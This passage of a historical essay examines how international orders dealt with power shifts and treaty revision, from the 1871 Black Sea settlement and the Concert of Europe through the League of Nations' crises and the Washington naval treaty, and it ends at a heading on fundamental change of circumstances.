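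Bismarck did not want a second war while France was still fighting, so he proposed a conference, provided that it did not discuss his conflict with France. Britain agreed on condition that nobody assumed the outcome in advance. Mosse shows that Britain and Russia nevertheless arranged a great deal beforehand. In early December the Russian ambassador, Baron Brunnow, gave Granville a draft of his opening statement and readily accepted Granville's changes.

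The conference opened in London on 17 January 1871. The delegates, including Russia's, began by signing a declaration that, as "an essential principle of the law of nations", no power can free itself from a treaty or modify its terms without the consent of the other parties, given by amicable arrangement. A French representative later joined them, and on 13 March they signed a treaty that abolished the Black Sea clauses.

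Each government could take something home:

- Russia recovered the right to a fleet and arsenals in the Black Sea.
- Britain got its principle without a war. It also got a new rule allowing the sultan to open the Straits in peacetime to the warships of friendly powers, if he thought this necessary to protect what was left of the 1856 settlement.
- The Ottoman Empire lost its buffer but gained that discretion over the Straits. Its leading minister, Ali Pasha, was grateful to have avoided a war that he expected to be ruinous.
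- Prussia repaid Russia and kept the peace terms for France off the agenda.

Writers have disagreed about the conference ever since, and Bederman collects their verdicts. The French jurist Louis Renault called it a "diplomatic comedy". Pouritch argued in 1918 that the delegates had in effect accepted the doctrine of changed circumstances and only given it a procedure. Smith (2024), in *Until the Music Stopped*, recounts the same dispute between two Oxford professors on the letters page of The Times in 1885. The historian E. A. Freeman wrote that no state keeps a treaty a day longer than is convenient. T. E. Holland, who taught international law, cited the London declaration in reply. He conceded that states could evade it but insisted that it restrained them.

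Pouritch's reading fits the events best. Russia had openly breached the treaty, and within five months the powers had turned the breach into a negotiated revision. The declaration could not have stopped Russia in 1870, when nobody was ready to fight. It was more useful in 1878, after Russia had defeated the Ottomans and dictated a peace at San Stefano. Britain cited the 1871 declaration when it demanded that Russia submit the terms to the other signatories. This time Russia faced a British fleet near Constantinople and a hostile Austria-Hungary, and it agreed to a congress.

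### The second Concert, 1878–1908

The Congress of Berlin broke up the large Bulgaria that Russia had created at San Stefano. The northern part became a self-governing principality. The south, named Eastern Rumelia, remained an Ottoman province with its own administration, and Macedonia went back to direct Ottoman rule. Austria-Hungary received the right to occupy Bosnia and Herzegovina, though they legally still belonged to the sultan.

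Smith argues that the congress also founded a second Concert of Europe, whose seven members were Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Austria-Hungary, Russia and the Ottoman Empire. Its first rule was that members respect one another's sovereignty and territory, and they were to settle disputes by consultation rather than force. No two of them went to war with each other from 1878 until Italy attacked the Ottomans in 1911. In his account, the serious challenges for most of this period came from people appealing to national or human rights, and rarely from governments appealing to the balance of power.

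The Bulgarian crisis of 1885 is one of his two main cases. Eastern Rumelia declared its union with Bulgaria, Serbia invaded Bulgaria to get compensation, and Greece prepared to seize Ottoman land for the same reason. The ambassadors of the powers met in Constantinople and devised a solution in which the prince of Bulgaria became the sultan's governor in Eastern Rumelia, which gave the two territories one ruler but let the sultan keep his title to the province. The powers also sent warships to restrain Greece. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, had at first pressed for full union because he wanted a strong Bulgaria as a barrier against Russia, but he later accepted the common position, and his successor, Gladstone, kept to it.

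Lascurettes takes a much more negative view of these decades and thinks the Concert survived after 1856 in name only. He points out that the colonial scramble began to harm politics in Europe itself.

The choice between these views depends partly on what counts as success. Smith relies heavily on newspapers, including counts of how often British and Austrian papers mentioned the Concert. He acknowledges that it proves little if these mentions coincided with peace, so he reads the coverage of particular crises closely. Such coverage is good evidence of how governments justified themselves in public, but weaker evidence of why they acted. The Ottoman Empire's protection was also often a formality. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, Austria-Hungary ran Bosnia, and the sultan's authority in Eastern Rumelia was mostly nominal.

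But such fictions were useful because they let control of a province change hands while its legal owner stayed the same, which the borders of 1815 had never allowed. An order can absorb much change this way, as long as nobody insists that legal ownership match actual control.

### From Bosnia to the Balkan conferences, 1908–1913

In 1908 Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia. Reformers known as the Young Turks had taken control in Constantinople, and a revived Ottoman government might have reclaimed the province. Bulgaria declared full independence at about the same time. Austria-Hungary and Bulgaria both refused to attend a conference, and Germany backed the Austrian refusal. Over the following months the other powers accepted the annexation one by one. Russia, still weak from its defeat by Japan in 1905, did so under German pressure.

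Smith dates the end of the second Concert to this crisis. He argues that national claims had strained the Concert for thirty years, but that old-fashioned power politics destroyed it. He probably separates the two causes too sharply. By his own account, many supporters of annexation hoped to make the empire's South Slavs a third partner alongside Austrians and Hungarians, so the national question was one of the reasons for the power politics.

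In both 1871 and 1909, a great power broke a treaty and kept what it had gained. But in 1871 Russia went to London, signed a statement of the rule and accepted a new arrangement for the Straits, so the other powers got something in return. In 1909 there was no conference, and Russia came away humiliated.

In 1911 Italy invaded Libya, which was then Ottoman territory. The next year Serbia, Bulgaria, Greece and Montenegro attacked the Ottomans and took nearly all their remaining land in Europe. The ambassadors of the powers met in London from December 1912 to deal with the consequences. Smith calls this conference impotent and says it did little more than recognise what armies had already decided.

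The great powers' response to the First Balkan War gives some support to Müller's argument that the Concert lasted until 1914. The powers created an independent Albania on land that the victors had largely overrun, denied Serbia the Adriatic port it wanted, and made Montenegro give up Scutari, which it had just captured. Still, Austrian threats of force contributed to these results, and many in Vienna concluded that ultimatums worked better than conferences.

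### How far the balance moved

The most widely used figures for the economic shift come from Paul Bairoch's *International Industrialization Levels from 1750 to 1980* (1982). They are estimates, less certain for Russia than for Britain, but the main trends are clear. The table gives each country's percentage share of world manufacturing output.

| Country | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22.9 | 18.5 | 13.6 |
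| Germany | 8.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
| Russia | 7.6 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| France | 7.8 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Austria-Hungary | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| United States | 14.7 | 23.6 | 32.0 |

Britain manufactured nearly three times as much as Germany in 1880 but slightly less by 1913. About three-quarters of the rise in Germany's share of world manufacturing came before 1900, during the long peace. The United States gained far more than Germany and overtook Britain without a war between them. If a change in industrial rank were enough to bring down an international order, conflict should have come earlier, and possibly between Britain and the United States.

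The Russian figures are more surprising, given how much German leaders feared Russian growth. Russian output grew by about 60 per cent between 1900 and 1913, but German output grew by more than 90 per cent, so Russia was falling further behind in manufacturing. German leaders had other reasons to be afraid. Russia had some 175 million people to Germany's 67 million, and its army had recovered from the war with Japan. French loans were paying for railways that would bring Russian troops to the German border faster, and Russia was due to complete a large army expansion in 1917.

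### The dispute over 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia even if Russia intervened, and within six weeks five of the great powers were at war.

Some historians see this as a preventive war by Germany, and there are documents to support them. At a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, said that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came the better. On 18 July 1914 the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote to the German ambassador in London that Russia would be ready to fight in a few years and would then crush Germany by weight of numbers. Fritz Fischer, in *War of Illusions* (1969), argued that German leaders had been preparing for war since the 1912 meeting, although he stressed ambition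 as much as fear. Dale Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), treats fear of Russia as the central motive.

Germany passed up a much better opportunity in 1905, when Russia had lost a war and was in revolution. This is only weak evidence against the preventive war explanation, because a preventive war makes sense only to a state that expects to decline, and Russia did not look like a growing threat in 1905. The early date of Moltke's remark is a stronger objection, because no war followed for a year and a half, and historians dispute whether the meeting decided anything.

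If this reading is right, the power shift that helped to end the order was Russia's expected rise, most of which had not happened yet, rather than the shift between Britain and Germany that stands out in the table. The Germans may have overestimated Russia, as Europeans had before 1854. Russia's army suffered a disastrous defeat at Tannenberg in the first month of the war, and the state collapsed in 1917. But even a mistaken expectation of a power shift can create a commitment problem.

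Other historians put more weight on alliances and miscalculation. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility among several capitals, whose leaders misread one another's intentions and took risks in the expectation that others would back down. The Franco-Russian alliance and the German promise to Austria-Hungary turned a Balkan quarrel into a European one. Many in Berlin hoped that Russia would give way, as it had in 1909. On 26 July 1914 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, proposed another conference of ambassadors in London, and Germany declined, saying it could not bring its ally before a European court. On this account, the order failed because states had tied themselves to allies and no longer used the procedures that had worked the year before. The power shift was at most a background condition, and a stable balance of power would not have removed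 the danger.

A third explanation starts from the decline of the Ottoman Empire. The Balkan Wars had almost doubled the size of Serbia, which had the sympathy of many South Slavs in Austria-Hungary. Paul Schroeder argued in *World War I as Galloping Gertie* (1972) that the other powers had stopped caring whether Austria-Hungary survived and were undermining its position. Bairoch's figures show no fall in Austria-Hungary's share of manufacturing between 1880 and 1913, so its weakness was more political and diplomatic than economic. In this explanation too, the balance of power changed, but the danger came from weak states whose collapse the other powers could not agree how to manage, rather than from a rising state that wanted a larger share.

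Balkan events and the alliances explain why a crisis arose in July 1914 and drew in so many states. They do not explain very well why Germany, which had helped to contain the Balkan crisis of 1912–13, was willing to risk a general war over the next one. Fear of how strong Russia would be by 1917 explains this better. The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the claim that power shifts end orders. Germany's industrial rise was compatible with peace for decades, but peace came to seem dangerous to German leaders because they believed that within about three years Russia would be too strong to fight.

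## The League of Nations and the naval ratios, 1919–1939

The First World War broke up the Russian, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires, left Germany disarmed and discredited the diplomacy that had preceded it. The victors met in Paris in 1919 and founded the League of Nations, a permanent organisation with a written constitution, the Covenant, and a vote for every member. According to Lascurettes, US President Woodrow Wilson deliberately made it the opposite of the Concert of Europe, which had relied on informal understandings among the strongest states.

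In 1922 five of the victors signed a naval treaty in Washington that fixed the size of their battle fleets. The treaty matched the fleets of its day quite closely, but the League never reflected the real distribution of power. Japan gave notice that it would leave the League in 1933 and did the same for the naval treaty in 1934.

### The machinery of the League

The Covenant formed the first part of the Treaty of Versailles, the peace with Germany, and came into force with it on 10 January 1920. The US State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)* gives the text with notes on its later history. Every member had one vote in the Assembly. The smaller Council had permanent seats for the five principal victors (the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan) and four seats for members elected by the Assembly. A permanent seat carried formal rank but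 no extra votes. Under Article 5, most decisions in both bodies needed the agreement of every member present, so Belgium, one of the first four elected members, could block most Council decisions just as Britain could.

In Article 10, members promised to respect and preserve one another's territory and independence against outside attack. This guaranteed the borders of 1919, including those the defeated states most resented. The guarantee was weaker than it sounded because the Council could only advise members on how to carry it out.

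The Covenant restricted war but did not forbid it. Under Articles 12 to 15, League members agreed to take serious disputes to arbitration, a court or the Council, and to wait three months after the ruling or report before fighting. If all the Council members outside the dispute agreed on a report, no League member could go to war with a party that complied with it. If they disagreed, each League member was free to do what it thought right.

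Under Article 16, a member that went to war in breach of these rules was treated as having committed an act of war against all the others, which had to cut off trade, finance and personal contact with it immediately. The Council would also recommend what armed forces each member should contribute, but members did not have to follow the recommendation.

League members soon retreated from automatic sanctions. In October 1921 the Assembly approved amendments that would have let the Council postpone sanctions for members likely to suffer from them. The amendments never came into force, but the Assembly also resolved that each member should decide for itself whether a breach of the Covenant had occurred, and governments followed this rule in practice.

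The powers of 1815 had left enforcement to the states that a breach injured. Article 16 of the League Covenant extended the duty to every member, so even Uruguay was supposed to give up its trade with Japan over the invasion of Manchuria.

### The missing great powers

The US Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles in November 1919 and again in March 1920, which kept the United States out of the League. Much of the dispute concerned Article 10, which many senators feared could draw the country into wars without a vote of Congress. Facing History & Ourselves' *The League of Nations* attributes the refusal to a wider determination among Americans never again to join a foreign war.

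The Covenant required the president of the United States to call the League's first meetings, so Wilson summoned a body that his own country never joined. When the United States made a separate peace with Germany in 1921, it rejected any obligation under the Covenant. The Senate added that nobody could represent the country in an agency set up under the treaty unless Congress authorized it by law. As late as January 1935, the Senate voted 52 to 36 for joining the League's court, short of the two-thirds majority needed.

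Germany had asked to join immediately, as an equal. Its delegates in Paris offered to accept the military limits in the peace treaty if these were the beginning of general disarmament. The Allies replied that Germany would first have to pass "a definite test" of its intentions. Germany entered in September 1926 with a permanent seat on the Council, after accepting its western borders in the Locarno treaties. Brazil had blocked Germany's entry that spring because it wanted a permanent seat too, and it left the League when it did not get one. Soviet Russia was fighting a civil war in 1919 and regarded the League as a capitalist alliance. It joined only in 1934, when it had come to fear Germany and Japan.

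| Country | Joined | Gave notice | Membership ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | January 1920 | – | April 1946, when the League dissolved |
| France | January 1920 | April 1941, later disowned | April 1946, when the League dissolved |
| Japan | January 1920 | March 1933 | March 1935 |
| Italy | January 1920 | December 1937 | December 1939 |
| Germany | September 1926 | October 1933 | October 1935 |
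| Soviet Union | September 1934 | – | December 1939, by expulsion |
| United States | never | – | – |

The League never had more than five of these seven as active members. For about six months in 1934 and 1935, six were formally members, but Germany and Japan had already given notice that they would leave. By Bairoch's estimates, the United States, which never joined, produced 39 per cent of the world's manufactures in 1928, while Britain, France, Italy and Japan together produced about 22. Any League trade embargo would therefore leave the world's largest manufacturer free to sell to the target country.

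The terms of 1919 also relied on Germany and Russia staying weak, a flaw that was easier to miss at the time. Both countries were so weak in 1919 that the victors could draw the map of eastern Europe without them, and Poland's borders in particular depended on neither recovering. The treaty limited Germany's army to 100,000 men, but Germany still had far more people and industry than France. Its recovery was therefore predictable, though nobody could know when it would come or who would govern Germany by then.

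### Manchuria, 1931–33

On 18 September 1931, Japanese army officers set off an explosion beside a Japanese-owned railway in Manchuria, a region of north-eastern China where Japan kept troops. They blamed the Chinese and used it as a pretext to occupy the region. China appealed to the Council under Article 11, which covered any threat of war but let the parties to a dispute vote. In October thirteen members voted to set a deadline for Japan to withdraw, but Japan's vote against it defeated the motion. In December the Council, with Japan's consent, decided to send a commission of inquiry under the Earl of Lytton.

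In January 1932 China got around the Japanese veto by invoking Article 15, under which the parties' votes did not count. The dispute then went to the Assembly. By the time Lytton reported, in October, the Japanese army had set up a state called Manchukuo and Japan had recognised it. In February 1933 the Assembly found against Japan, adopted Lytton's detailed proposals for a settlement and set up a committee to coordinate non-recognition of Manchukuo. Only Japan voted against, and a month later it gave notice that it would leave the League, complaining of the Assembly's "gross errors" about the Far East.

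The League imposed no sanctions. China and Japan had not declared war on each other, and the Assembly avoided finding that Japan had resorted to war in breach of the Covenant, which would have triggered Article 16. There were also practical reasons for caution. The United States, Japan's largest export market, refused to recognise Manchukuo but would not join an embargo. The Soviet Union, the only other great power with a large army nearby, was also outside the League. Britain had the largest fleet of any member, but its base at Singapore was unfinished, and a financial crisis forced the country off the gold standard three days after the explosion.

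It is hard to see a power shift in this crisis, which mainly revealed a weakness that had existed since 1920. Japan had been the strongest military power in the region since it defeated Russia in 1905, and the League's members had never been able to coerce it there without American help.

### Abyssinia, 1935–36

Italy was a much easier target for sanctions than Japan. It was weaker, imported most of its fuel, and had to send its troops to East Africa through the Suez Canal, which Britain controlled. On 3 October 1935, Italy's dictator, Benito Mussolini, invaded Abyssinia (now Ethiopia), a League member since 1923. Four days later, the members of the Council found that Italy had violated Article 12.

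This time some fifty members agreed to impose sanctions. From November they stopped arms sales and loans to Italy, banned imports from Italy, and cut off exports of rubber, tin, aluminium, nickel, several other metals and ores, and transport animals. The sanctions did not cover oil, coal or steel, and Britain left the Suez Canal open.

The official reason for leaving out oil was that an embargo could not work without the United States, which produced more than half of the world's supply. The League had therefore limited its list to goods its members largely controlled. The American government asked companies to limit oil shipments to Italy, but it had no law to compel them, and shipments rose. In February 1936 a committee of experts reported that a full embargo would become effective in about three and a half months if American exports did not exceed their normal level.

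The political reasons were probably more important. Mussolini had let the other governments know that he would treat an oil embargo as an act of war. The British navy expected to win such a war, but would have done most of the fighting and might have lost ships it needed against Japan. The French prime minister, Pierre Laval, wanted Italy as an ally against Germany. In December 1935 he and the British foreign secretary, Sir Samuel Hoare, secretly agreed on a plan to offer Italy a large part of Abyssinia. The plan leaked to the press, and the public outcry in Britain forced Hoare to resign. The oil embargo was still under discussion in March 1936, when German troops marched into the Rhineland, the border zone Germany had promised to keep demilitarised. France was now even less willing to quarrel with Italy. In May the Italians took Addis Ababa, the Abyssinian capital, and in July the League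 lifted the sanctions.

Mussolini reportedly told Hitler in 1938 that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Abyssinia within a week. The story comes from Hitler's interpreter and may well be an exaggeration. The experts' estimate is a better guide, and it suggests an early embargo would have had a fair chance of working, at least if the Americans had cooperated.

The League's members were too weak to act in Manchuria, but in Abyssinia Britain and France were clearly stronger than Italy. Their restraint had more to do with Germany, which had openly begun to rearm in March 1935. As Germany grew stronger, Britain and France valued Italian friendship more than the independence of a distant member state, so a power shift in central Europe weakened enforcement in Africa. Although the Covenant treated each breach as a separate case, governments had to consider all their possible enemies at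 once.

Afterwards the League survived mostly in name. When Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, it informed the secretary-general that Austria had "ceased to be a member". The Assembly decided that this was not a valid notice of withdrawal, but it asked for no further contributions from Austria. By the end of 1939 ten states had withdrawn. On 14 December 1939, more than three months after Britain and France went to war with Germany, the Council held its last meeting and expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland. The Soviet Union was the only member the League ever expelled.

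### Article 19 and the revision of treaties

The Covenant protected the borders of 1919 in Article 10, but Article 19 offered a way to reconsider them. Wilson's early draft combined both ideas in a single clause, which guaranteed members' territory but allowed later changes in line with national self-determination if three-quarters of the delegates approved. One of his legal advisers objected that this would make discontent permanent, and the power to change borders disappeared from the draft. Article 19 only let the Assembly advise members to reconsider treaties that had "become inapplicable" and to consider international conditions that threatened world peace.

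Bolivia made one of the first attempts to use the article. It had more than 400 kilometres of Pacific coast at independence but lost all of it to Chile in a war that began in 1879. The International Court of Justice's *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean* (2018) recounts what followed. In the peace treaty of 1904, Bolivia recognised the coast as Chilean "absolutely and in perpetuity". In return, Chile built a railway from the port of Arica to the Bolivian highlands and gave Bolivian trade free transit. On 1 November 1920, Bolivia asked the League to revise the treaty.

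A commission of jurists ruled Bolivia's request inadmissible because only the states that had signed a treaty could modify it. The jurists also read the word "inapplicable" narrowly, to mean that conditions had changed so radically that nobody could reasonably apply the treaty. Bolivia withdrew its request in September 1921 but reserved the right to submit it again. The Chilean delegate answered that Chile would always oppose putting the matter on the agenda. Direct talks between the two countries in 1922 and 1923 also failed.

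A more promising chance came in 1926, when the American secretary of state, Frank Kellogg, proposed that Chile and Peru give Bolivia the two provinces they were disputing, Tacna and Arica. Bolivia accepted. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 1 October 2018* (2018), Chile replied that the plan went much further than it was willing to go, and Peru rejected it. In 1929 the two countries divided the provinces and agreed that neither would cede any of the land to a third state without the other's consent. Bolivia now needed the agreement of two governments instead of one. It later sued to establish that Chile was obliged to negotiate, and lost in 2018.

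China's case was stronger. Under treaties that foreign powers had imposed in the nineteenth century, it could not charge import duties above 5 per cent, and many foreigners answered only to their own countries' courts. In some respects, China had a lower status than the countries it had helped to defeat in the First World War. *Revision of Unequal Treaties* (Chu, 1925) collected the speeches Chu had given as China's delegate to the Assembly that September. He argued that the treaties belonged to a different age and no longer fitted China's place in the world. He also pointed out that Germany and its allies had lost their privileges in China by losing the war, while nearly all the states that had fought on China's side still had theirs.

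The resolution Chu eventually proposed noted that the powers were about to hold a conference in China and expressed hope for a satisfactory solution "at an early date". It did not mention Article 19, and Chu did not ask the Assembly to declare any treaty inapplicable. The Assembly adopted the resolution without debate. In 1929 China tried to have a committee study how the article could be made effective, but the Assembly only confirmed that any member could ask it to consider giving advice.

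China recovered control of its tariffs through separate agreements between 1928 and 1930, after the Nationalist government had united most of the country and the powers had more reason to deal with it. The United States and Britain gave up their special courts in 1943, when they needed China as an ally against Japan.

The Assembly never gave formal advice under Article 19. It could only have made a recommendation, and the state that benefited from a treaty could probably have blocked even that, though lawyers disagreed about whether its vote would count. The word "inapplicable" was also a problem, because the treaties that states most wanted to change were the ones in daily use. Chile argued, reasonably, that a treaty it had carried out could not be inapplicable. Any successful appeal would also have set a precedent against France, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia, which all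 held land under the peace treaties.

Germany, the most obvious candidate to use Article 19, got better results by dealing with the great powers directly. They reduced its reparations in 1924 and 1929 and practically ended them in 1932. The last occupying troops left the Rhineland in 1930, five years early. In December 1932, seven weeks before Hitler became chancellor, Britain, France and Italy accepted Germany's claim to equal rights in armaments, within a system that would give security to all.

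Turkey also succeeded outside Article 19. In 1936 it asked the signatories of the 1923 peace to let it fortify the Turkish Straits again, arguing partly from the law on changed circumstances. They met at Montreux and agreed within a month. Britain, which wanted Turkey on its side, preferred this request to Germany's action in the Rhineland that spring. Revision was possible when the states that had to consent expected to gain from it, which suggests that the lack of a good procedure was not the main obstacle.

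### Carr and the case for peaceful change

In the 1930s "peaceful change" meant revising treaties and borders by procedure instead of war. Its best-known advocate was E. H. Carr, a British historian who had been a junior diplomat at the Paris conference. In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), he argued that every international settlement reflects the strength of the states that made it, and that those states come to believe that what suits them is good for everyone and treat any challenge as a threat to peace. Because the balance of power keeps shifting, he argued, a settlement that cannot be revised peacefully will eventually be changed by war.

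Carr did not think a court could solve this problem, because courts apply existing law and the dispute was over whether that law should change. There was also no world parliament to change it. He looked instead to labour relations. Employers had once treated strikes as crimes, but they learned to bargain with trade unions, and both sides settled most disputes without a strike because each knew that one was possible. States might learn to bargain in the same way, each knowing that war was possible. Carr added that strength alone would not be enough, since a bargain would last only if both sides thought it reasonably fair.

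Carr's main example of peaceful change damaged his case. At Munich in September 1938, Britain, France and Italy agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland, the mostly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. In the first edition, Carr called the negotiations "the nearest approach in recent years" to settling a major question by peaceful change. German troops occupied Prague less than six months after Munich, and Carr dropped the passage from the 1946 edition.

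Critics object that revision of this kind rewarded aggressors. The democratic German governments of the 1920s had won their concessions slowly and with much argument. Between March 1935 and September 1938, Hitler brought back conscription, obtained Britain's consent to a larger navy, put troops in the Rhineland, annexed Austria and gained the Sudetenland, all by threats or by breaking treaties. Other governments could conclude that these methods worked better than negotiation.

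Munich also shows why a concession may fail to satisfy a rising state. In Powell's model, giving more to a state that has grown stronger should reduce the danger by closing the gap between its power and its benefits. But the Sudetenland contained Czechoslovakia's frontier fortifications, without which the rest of the country could hardly defend itself. Ceding it increased Germany's power along with its benefits, so a new gap opened at once. The comparison with labour relations fails here too, because a pay rise does not give workers control of the factory, and a union normally wants the firm to survive.

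Carr's defenders can reply that the right time for concessions was the 1920s, when a democratic government would have got the credit. That is plausible, but evidence from 1930 weakens the argument. The last foreign troops left the Rhineland at the end of June, and in September the Nazis increased their seats in the German parliament from 12 to 107. Unemployment evidently mattered more to voters than the end of the occupation.

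### The Washington ratios

At the end of the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning new battleships. The American programme of 1916 would have created the largest fleet in the world, and Japan was spending almost a third of its government budget on its navy. None of the three could easily stop alone. On 6 February 1922 they signed a treaty with France and Italy that limited the total tonnage of each country's capital ships, meaning its battleships and battlecruisers (UK Foreign Office, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, 1924).

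| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

These totals limited the replacement ships each country could build. For the time being, the Americans kept 18 capital ships, the British 22 and the Japanese 10. The Japanese fleet came to 301,320 tons and the American to 500,650, so the two were already at a ratio of about three to five. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions no country could start building one for ten years.

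Explicit figures make an agreement easy to check, but they also make every party's rank public. France found its ratio insulting. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, it had first demanded 350,000 tons and gave way partly because of concessions on cruisers and submarines. When it ratified the treaty, it declared that the ratios did not reflect the relative importance of each country's maritime interests.

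The treaty provided for change much more carefully than the Covenant did. Under Article XXI, any party that thought a change of circumstances had materially affected its naval security could call a conference to reconsider the terms. The United States was also to arrange a conference after eight years to consider new technology. Article XXIII kept the treaty in force until 31 December 1936 and, after that, until two years after any party gave notice. Notice from one party would end the treaty for all five. A limit on the computing power used to train an AI system would be a modern counterpart to the treaty's tonnage limits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) includes the Washington treaty in a survey of precedents.

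### Why Japan accepted the lower share

Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage. Its naval staff believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. An attacking American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's at 70 per cent and 1.67 times as strong at 60 per cent, so the difference could, on paper, decide a war. But American codebreakers were reading the delegation's telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for 60 per cent.

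In exchange, Japan got Article XIX, in which the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to build no new fortifications or naval bases in most of their Pacific islands. The rule covered Guam and the American-ruled Philippines but not Hawaii, so an American fleet would have to fight thousands of miles from its nearest major base. It also covered Hong Kong but not Singapore. Japan accepted the same restriction on Formosa (now Taiwan) and several smaller island groups, but its home islands were close by. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* adds that the head of Japan's delegation, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet, making it less of a threat to Japan.

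The Washington treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons but did not limit their number, so the navies began to compete in cruisers. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, closed most of this gap. It also extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936, as NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* records. Japan was allowed close to 70 per cent of American tonnage in smaller warships overall, but less in heavy cruisers, and many naval officers accused the government of overruling the navy on a question of defence. A nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, that November, and he died of his wounds the following year.

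### The end of the ratios

At talks in London in 1934, the Japanese demanded a common upper limit that would give all the major navies the right to equal fleets. They presented this as a matter of security and national honour. The Americans and the British refused because they had to divide their ships between oceans, so equal fleets would let Japan dominate the western Pacific.

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for the earliest possible exit from the treaty. Time magazine reported that the whole world had long expected the move. Japanese delegates attended a further conference in London but walked out in January 1936, after the other powers again rejected parity. The treaty expired on 31 December 1936. Japan's exit was lawful, and the two years' notice gave the other parties time to prepare but brought them no closer to a new bargain.

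Some Japanese officers thought leaving was a mistake. Yamamoto Isoroku, the admiral who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had lived in the United States and seen its factories and oil fields. *Washington Naval Treaty* quotes his view that Japan "lacks the power for a naval race with America" and that the ratio mainly restricted the other side. Bairoch's figures show that the United States produced about twelve times as much as Japan in 1928, so a ratio of five to three gave Japan a far larger share of naval power than it could have won by building. In July 1940 the US Congress authorised about 1.3 million tons of new warships, roughly four times the tonnage of capital ships that the treaty had allowed Japan.

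For most of the treaty's life, the United States did not build all the ships it was allowed, because Congress would not pay for them. Japan built close to its limits, so the actual ratio of its fleet to the American one was better than three to five. In March 1934, nine months before Japan gave notice of withdrawal, Congress authorised construction up to the full treaty level. Japan was therefore about to lose ground even if the treaty survived, though much less than it lost without one. In 1941 Japanese planners estimated that their fleet was about 70 per cent as large as the American one and would fall to about 30 per cent by 1944. Those who wanted war took this as a reason to fight a preventive war soon.

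A power shift is a weak explanation for Japan's decision to leave. Japan's share of world manufacturing rose from 3.3 per cent in 1928 to 5.2 per cent in 1938, but was still only a sixth of the American share. More had changed inside the Japanese navy, where opponents of the treaty forced many of its supporters into retirement in 1933 and 1934. After the conquest of Manchuria, the navy also faced a more hostile United States. Katō's successors judged the ratio by the rank it gave Japan rather than, as he had, by what it prevented the Americans from building.

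### Explanations for the League's failure

The economic balance among the great powers changed much less between the wars than the military balance did. Bairoch puts Germany's share of world manufacturing at 11.6 per cent in 1928 and 12.7 in 1938. Britain's rose slightly, from 9.9 to 10.7, while France's fell from 6.0 to 4.4. The Soviet share grew fastest, from 5.3 to 9.0, but the Soviet Union did not bring down the order. Germany had an army of 100,000 men when Hitler took office and could mobilise several million by 1939. It rearmed in breach of the peace treaty, and Britain and France could have tried to stop it in the early years, so this power shift was partly a result of the League's failure to enforce the order.

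The evidence, especially from Manchuria, better fits the view that the League's membership did not match the distribution of power from the start. American membership might not have led to American sanctions, given the public mood, but it would at least have required the United States to take part in the decision. In the Abyssinian crisis, American absence made an effective oil embargo difficult and also gave the other governments a convenient excuse for not imposing one.

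The League's weak rules mattered less than is often assumed. The unanimity rule delayed action over Manchuria in 1931, but Japan could no longer block a finding once China changed the procedure. In 1935 the Council took only four days to reach one over Abyssinia. The League could also be effective when the great powers agreed, as in 1925, when it made Greece withdraw from Bulgaria and pay compensation. The University of Oregon's *Twentieth-Century International Organization* compares the League's role to cleaning the stable after the great powers had come back from their rides. Better voting rules would not have given Britain or France a stronger interest in fighting for Manchuria or Abyssinia. Franklin Roosevelt drew a similar conclusion when he planned the United Nations Security Council, and Lascurettes notes that he went back to the Concert as a guide.

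The Depression explains the timing. It ruined Japanese silk farmers, put about six million Germans out of work and made governments everywhere reluctant to sacrifice trade by imposing sanctions. The Nazi share of the German vote rose from under 3 per cent in 1928 to 37 per cent in July 1932. The slump changed who governed Germany, and what the Japanese army could do unchecked, far more than it changed which states were strongest.

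German aims are the strongest objection to the view that a more flexible order would have survived. According to a record of a meeting in November 1937, Hitler told his commanders that Germany needed living space in Europe and could get it only by force. The occupation of Prague fits this, since few Germans lived there and self-determination could not justify it. A. J. P. Taylor argued in *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961) that Hitler was an opportunist who pursued much the same goals as earlier German statesmen and took what others offered. Most historians reject this, and even if Taylor was right about Hitler's method, an opportunist would have had no reason to stop while the offers continued.

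Japan and Italy might have stayed within the postwar order. Japanese governments accepted both the League and the naval ratio through the 1920s, and a better trading position might have kept such governments in power. Mussolini wanted an empire but knew that Britain had the stronger navy, and he might have called off the invasion of Ethiopia in 1935 if Britain had closed the Suez Canal. Deterring Germany after 1933, however, required a stronger coalition than Britain and France could form without the United States or the Soviet Union.

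## Fundamental change of circumstances in treaty law

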